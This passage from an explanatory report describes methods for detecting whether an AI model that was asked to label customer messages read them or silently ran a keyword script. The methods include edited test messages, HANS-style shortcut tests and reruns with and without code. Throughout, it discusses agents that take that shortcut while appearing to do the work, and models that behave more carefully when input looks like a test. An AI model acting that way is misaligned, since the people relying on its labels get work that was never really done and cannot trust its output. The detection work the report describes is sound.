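Some patterns in the labels are visible without fitting anything, but all of them have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Why a keyword script produces it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High precision with low recall | The words on the list are good signs of a cancellation, but many requests don't contain them | A cautious reader, or a narrow definition in the prompt |
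| Misses concentrated in paraphrases | "Close everything on my side" contains none of the patterns | Instructions to count only explicit requests |
| False alarms on negated keywords | The search finds "cancel" in "don't cancel" | A reader that gives the word too much weight |
| A large default category | Every message without a match becomes "other" | Rare positives, or failed model calls stored as "other" |
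| The same label for all texts with a given keyword | The search ignores the rest of the message | A word that really does settle the label |

People can show the first pattern too. In the central-bank study, one person who had read the texts produced labels with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.91, measured against the majority view of several people. The keyword rule had a larger gap (0.87 and 0.60), but precision was higher than recall in both cases.

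The last pattern is probably the most useful, because the company can look for exceptions. Suppose the run flagged all nine messages that the keyword rule wrongly flags, while a known reader flagged only three of them. A reader with an independent one-in-three chance of flagging each message would flag all nine about once in 20,000 runs. The real chance is higher, since the mistakes may have a common cause. For example, a reader that counts questions about how to cancel as requests to cancel would flag every such question.

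Exceptions are stronger evidence, and they count against the script. A plain search for "cancel" gives "Please cancel my plan" and "Please don't cancel my plan" the same label, and the five-pattern script can't flag "Please close everything on my side". If the run got many such messages right, that script didn't produce the final labels. A longer script with a rule for "don't", or a model that corrected some of the script's labels afterwards, could still have produced them.

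Tasks with more than two categories can reveal the order of a script's rules. If the company had a separate category for refunds, a script that checked for "cancel" first would file every message containing both "cancel" and "refund" as a cancellation. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) sorted commits (saved changes to a program) by purpose, using keyword rules and three language models. Compared with 618 human labels, the keyword rules had a kappa of 0.38 and the language models 0.69 to 0.71. The rules labelled a commit as a correction whenever its message contained a sign of a bug fix, whatever else it contained, and their errors followed that order of priority. The rules were also the only method that left some commits without a category.

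A model that is given the text can also make regular errors. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) analysed wrong answers to questions about what characters in a story believe. GPT-4 had the story in its input, but some of its errors followed a pattern clear enough for the researchers to identify a heuristic. DeepSeek R1's errors on the harder questions did not point to any particular heuristic.

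### How much the evidence should change the company's mind

Suppose that one in ten runs like this uses a keyword script, and that a script is 20 times as likely as a reader to produce the pattern in the labels. Seeing that pattern raises the odds of a script from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69 percent. If only one run in a hundred uses a script, the same evidence gives a probability of 17 percent. The figure of 20 is invented, and the company could estimate a real one only by testing the method on many runs whose procedures it knows.

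It also shouldn't multiply the figures for separate signs as if they were independent. Low recall, missed paraphrases and a large "other" category are largely the same fact, because a script that finds only messages with certain words will miss paraphrases, and each one it misses lowers recall and adds to "other".

All this assumes that a reader's labels would differ from the script's. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) finds that when models judge whether a passage answers a search query, the presence of the query's words can mislead them into judging it relevant, even if the passage is nonsense or off topic. If a reader relied on "cancel" so heavily that its labels were identical to the script's, the company could not determine from the labels which procedure had produced them.

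## Rerunning with edited texts or different tools

If a keyword script and a reader would label ordinary messages the same way, the company can write messages that they would label differently and run the job again. This requires access to the model or a supplier who will label another file. A rerun tests the current procedure, so it is weak evidence about the old labels if the supplier has since changed models.

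### Four kinds of edit

An edited pair is a message and a minimally changed version of it, written so that a keyword rule and a reader should give different answers. The rule in this table uses the employee's list of "cancel", "refund" and "unsubscribe".

| Edit | Original | Edited version | Keyword rule | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated keyword | "I want to cancel." | "I do not want to cancel." | stays at "asks to cancel" | changes to "other" |
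| Quoted keyword | "Cancel my plan." | "My brother keeps saying 'cancel my plan', but I like it." | stays at "asks to cancel" | changes to "other" |
| No keyword | "Please cancel my account." | "Please close my account." | changes to "other" | stays at "asks to cancel" |
| Irrelevant word added | "Your app stops after a minute." | "Your app stops after a minute on my noise-cancelling headphones." | changes to "asks to cancel" | stays at "other" |

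The model's five-pattern script would classify "Please close my account" correctly, because "close my account" is one of its patterns. A company that doesn't know the patterns therefore needs to test several rewordings, such as "Please shut my account down" and "Please take me off your books".

In all four rows, the rule labels the original correctly and the edited version incorrectly. Its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, but it gets no pair fully right, while a coin toss would get a quarter of them. It makes sense to count a pair as correct only if both labels are correct.

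### Fifteen failures out of twenty

Suppose the company writes 20 edited messages and the run gets at least 15 of them wrong. If a reader fails 10 percent of such edits, and each failure is independent of the others, the probability of this is

P(15 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20

which comes to 9.5 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻¹¹. C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k edits fail.

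The 10 percent failure rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At a failure rate of 30 percent, the probability is about 0.004 percent, and at 50 percent it is 2 percent. The company can estimate the rate by giving a model the same edits in a run where the company knows the model read them.

Assuming independence is a bigger problem, because real edits share causes of failure. Suppose all 20 edits are negations, and one reader in ten misses negation and fails every edit, while the other nine never fail. The average failure rate is still 10 percent, but the probability of 15 or more failures is also 10 percent, about ten billion times what the formula gives. The company can reduce the problem by mixing the four kinds of edit, starting each edit from a different message and counting failures by kind.

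People also have to check the label of every edited message. For example, "I don't want to cancel, but you leave me no choice" contains a negated keyword but is still a request to cancel. Two people should label the edited messages without seeing the originals or the intended answers, and the company should drop any they disagree on.

A model can help write the edits, but many of its edits will be unusable. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a model wrote 5,673 altered versions of 100 problems, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which one model judges each rewrite, a second model corrects any failure once, and five automatic checks follow. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through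 LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), people reviewed only 10 percent of the 3,000 model-written examples. The company has only 20 edits, so it has no reason to review just a sample.

### HANS, CheckList and contrast sets

Before language models could run code, researchers developed this method to find learned shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task used in SNLI and MultiNLI. They suspected that models accept a hypothesis if all its words appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for many ordinary examples, but it fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". They also tested two narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within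 it.

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84 percent on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS it scored 95 to 99 percent where the shortcuts work and 4 to 16 percent where they fail. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent and were about equally accurate on both halves, so the second half isn't simply harder. A rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) gave similar results, with BERT averaging between 1 and 10 percent on the three groups where the shortcuts fail.

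BERT's failures clustered by template. It was right on 39 percent of the examples from one template and on none from another, in which the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Because the examples from that second template all test the same swap, a thousand failures on them are closer to one finding than to a thousand.

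When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored almost 100 percent on HANS. When they left out some of the templates, it did well on some of those and still scored 0 on others. A model can therefore pass a test because it was trained on that type of sentence, so the company has a reason to write its own edits instead of borrowing published ones. It may have to write the hardest ones by hand, because the automatic rewriter in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) almost never produced pairs in which all the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow (at most 2.1 percent of accepted rewrites).

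*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, which extends the idea to many language skills and three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, like the added headphones. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a certain direction. Invariance and directional tests don't need gold labels, so the company could use them on unlabelled messages.

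Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa had scored 93 and 95 percent on an ordinary sentiment benchmark. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the three services failed 98 to 100 percent of the time, BERT 74 percent and RoBERTa 30 percent. Another test, the closest to a quoted keyword, contrasts the writer's opinion with other people's, as in "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." Failure rates on that test ranged from 30 to 68 percent.

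In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small changes to real test items from ten datasets instead of filling in templates. The changes usually altered the correct label. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of items for which the model got the original and every edited version right.

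| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews by sentiment | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Arguments for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| True or false statements about two photos | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People did almost as well on the edited reviews as on the originals (93.9 against 94.3 percent), so the edits hadn't made the reviews much harder to judge. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 20 edits would take about an hour. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing edits, because the edits then drift towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that such tests can show that a model is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right. The company has the same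 problem, because a script with an extra rule for "not" would pass the negated edits.

### Recent models

Newer models do very well on some of these tests. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses pairs of sentences written in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. One sentence uses a slur against a woman, and the other condemns calling a woman that word. A rule that looks for the slur is right on exactly half of the 144 sentences. The best trained word-based classifier got 93 percent of the sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 82 percent of pairs. A leading language model got everything right. However, the paper presents that score as a ceiling, and short sentences built from templates are easier than real posts.

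Language models still have difficulty with negation in some settings. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent. These rates probably overstate how often the same models would mislabel a much more natural sentence, such as "Please don't cancel my plan", because people rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

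Failure rates also vary with the type of edit. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used 36 kinds of change and found an average failure rate of 18 percent, but the rates for individual tests ran from 0 to 80 percent. GPT-4 had the lowest average, 14 percent. The company's reader could plausibly have a failure rate of 10 percent or one much higher.

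An overall score can hide failures on one kind of item, as it did before HANS revealed them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) divides its questions into four groups and reports each model's score in its worst group. One very small model answered "yes" to nearly everything and scored 55 percent overall but 3 percent in its worst group. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50 percent in every group.

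### Why failed edits don't prove that a script ran

A model that reads every message can also fail on the edited texts. BERT received the HANS sentences in full and could not run a script, yet it answered much as a word-matching rule would.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a possible reason inside newer open models, which completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models had processed the "not", but a learned association outweighed it. The negation weakened their preference for the wrong answer, though usually not enough to reverse it. Switching off some attention modules, which pass information between words, largely restored the right preference.

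Models can also benefit from clues in a dataset without having seen its items. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), researchers wrote 368 new inference questions and deleted words from them. All eight language models held up better on questions written in the style of MultiNLI than on questions without its clues.

Fifteen failed edits therefore show that the labels depend on particular words, but not whether a search function or a language model is the cause. To find out which, the company has to change the tools and keep everything else the same.

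### The same messages with and without code

The company can give the same model the same messages in three ways. With code off, it pastes the messages into the model's input in batches of 50. With code on, it uploads the file and lets the model write and run programs. For the per-item run, its own program sends each message to the model in a separate request, without tools. The Oolong experiments covered part of this comparison, but on public data and without edited items.

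The table gives invented numbers of failures on 20 edited messages.

| Code off | Code on | One call per message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 2 | The model can read the edits but didn't when it had code, probably because it wrote a keyword script |
| 16 | 17 | 16 | The model relies on the keywords while reading, or the edited labels or the prompt are wrong |
| 14 | 17 | 2 | The model reads badly in batches, and the run with code may or may not have used a script |
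| 2 | 2 | 2 | These edits give no sign of a shortcut |

A general weakness with negation can't explain the 17 failures in the first row, because the same model handled nearly all the same sentences without code. But the harness may add its own instructions when code is on, or cut long messages short, and either could explain the failures. If the company has the log of its rerun, replaying the code can settle the question.

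Each set-up needs several runs, because an agent may write a script one time and read the messages the next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored 1,140 agent runs. Agents were right 90 percent of the time in conditions where they used similar tools on every run, and 61 percent of the time where their choice of tools varied more. The wording of their final answers almost never matched, even when the tool calls were identical. The company should therefore compare the labels and tool calls of, say, five runs per set-up. It should also look at each run separately, because an average could combine runs in which the model used a script with runs in which it read the messages.

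It should also compare the labels message by message. Suppose two per-item runs disagree on 12 of the 1,000 messages, while a code-on run and a per-item run disagree on 116. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain most of the 116 disagreements.

*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses McNemar's test to check whether rewording a question changes a model's answers. The test could miss these label changes because it measures only whether one run is right more often than the other on the messages where they disagree. If each run were right on 58 of those 116 messages, the statistic would be 0, even though more than one in nine of all the messages had a different label. The company should also count the disagreements and check whether most of them are on messages with negated keywords or no keyword.

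### Batch size and prompt wording

The three set-ups differ in the number of messages as well as in their tools. A per-item request contains one message, a code-off request contains 50, and the uploaded file contains 1,000. If the labels get worse, the cause could be the number of messages the model has to handle at once.

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100. At batch sizes of 250 and above, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points, and the program that collected the labels could not read many of their replies. On the task closest to the company's, a yes-or-no judgement of relevance, most models lost 5 to 9 points in batches of 1,000, enough that someone could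 easily mistake a batch effect for a tool effect.

Small batches can also fail. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72 percent of the items in one task when each prompt held ten items. If the company's program stored such answers as "other", the labels would have the large default category that a keyword script produces. The company can still use a provider's discounted batch service for the per-item runs, because that service sends each text as a separate request.

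The company can isolate the effect of the tool by adding a fourth set-up, in which it pastes in 50 messages at a time with code available. This set-up differs from the code-off runs only in whether the model can use code. Comparing it with the uploaded-file set-up shows the effect of how the messages arrive. If the model reads pasted messages but writes a keyword script for a file, the company can solve the problem by pasting the messages instead of uploading them.

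Prompt wording also needs to be varied, since "Label the messages in this file" may be more likely to lead the model to write a script than "Read each message and decide". *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) combined eight versions of a prompt with five batch sizes. In more than half of the configurations it tested, sending one text at a time did not give the most accurate labels. Testing only one wording or one batch size could easily have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the other. Testing two wordings in four set-ups, with five repeats of each combination, would take the company 40 runs.

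### Hiding the edits

The edited messages have to be mixed in with many ordinary ones. A model would probably just read a file of 20 messages, even if it would take a shortcut with 1,000. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic, where GPT-4o multiplied short numbers in text and used code for long ones. A list of sentences that all play on the word "cancel" also looks like a test, and a model might take more care with it than with normal work.

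The company can replace 20 of the 1,000 messages with edited ones, give them ordinary dates and message numbers, and scatter them through the file, except in the first few rows. If a model previews those rows and finds "I do not want to cancel", it may add a rule for "not" to its script, and the script would then pass a test it should fail. Each original should go in a different file from its edited version, so that the model doesn't get two nearly identical messages in the same file. Twenty messages can change the overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so the company has to score them separately.

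### Changing the definition

The company can also keep the same messages and change the category's definition. Suppose it keeps the name "asks to cancel" but now wants only customers who say they have asked before. "I asked you to cancel in March and you're still charging me" belongs in the category, while "Please cancel my plan from 1 June" no longer does, although both contain the keyword. If 20 of the 100 cancellation requests meet the new definition, a good reader should flag about 20 messages, but a script that still uses the five old patterns would flag the same 69 as before.

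The model's labels can follow the new definition even if it hasn't read the messages, because it might write a new script that also looks for "already" or "again". The company should therefore include messages like "Please cancel, I already have another provider", which contains "cancel" and "already" but doesn't mention an earlier request.

Labels that don't follow the definition also have more than one possible cause. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a name-swapping test like the one in *Codebook LLMs* on three sets of political texts to see whether the model's labels followed each definition to its new name or stayed with the original name. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, in percent. Most of the remaining labels fitted neither pattern.

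| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 11 | 56 |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13 | 21 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3 | 30 |

The model had each text in its prompt and used no keyword script, but it still failed to follow the definitions. Training on labelled examples improved the ordinary scores of Mistral and a small Llama model. It also made both models keep the original labels more often, by 5 to 29 points across all three sets of texts.

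Mishra and colleagues point out that their test concerns which definition goes with which name, not where a category's boundary lies. Narrowing "asks to cancel" is less confusing than giving one category another's definition, and a larger model might well follow the narrower definition. The company can check this by running the new definition with code off and with code on. If the labels match the new definition only when code is off, the model can apply the definition, and the problem is what it does when it has code.

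Any labelled examples in the prompt have to be relabelled to match the new definition. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the models followed the new definitions much more often. If the company left "Please cancel my plan from 1 June" in its prompt as an example of "asks to cancel", even a model that read every message might keep using the old definition.
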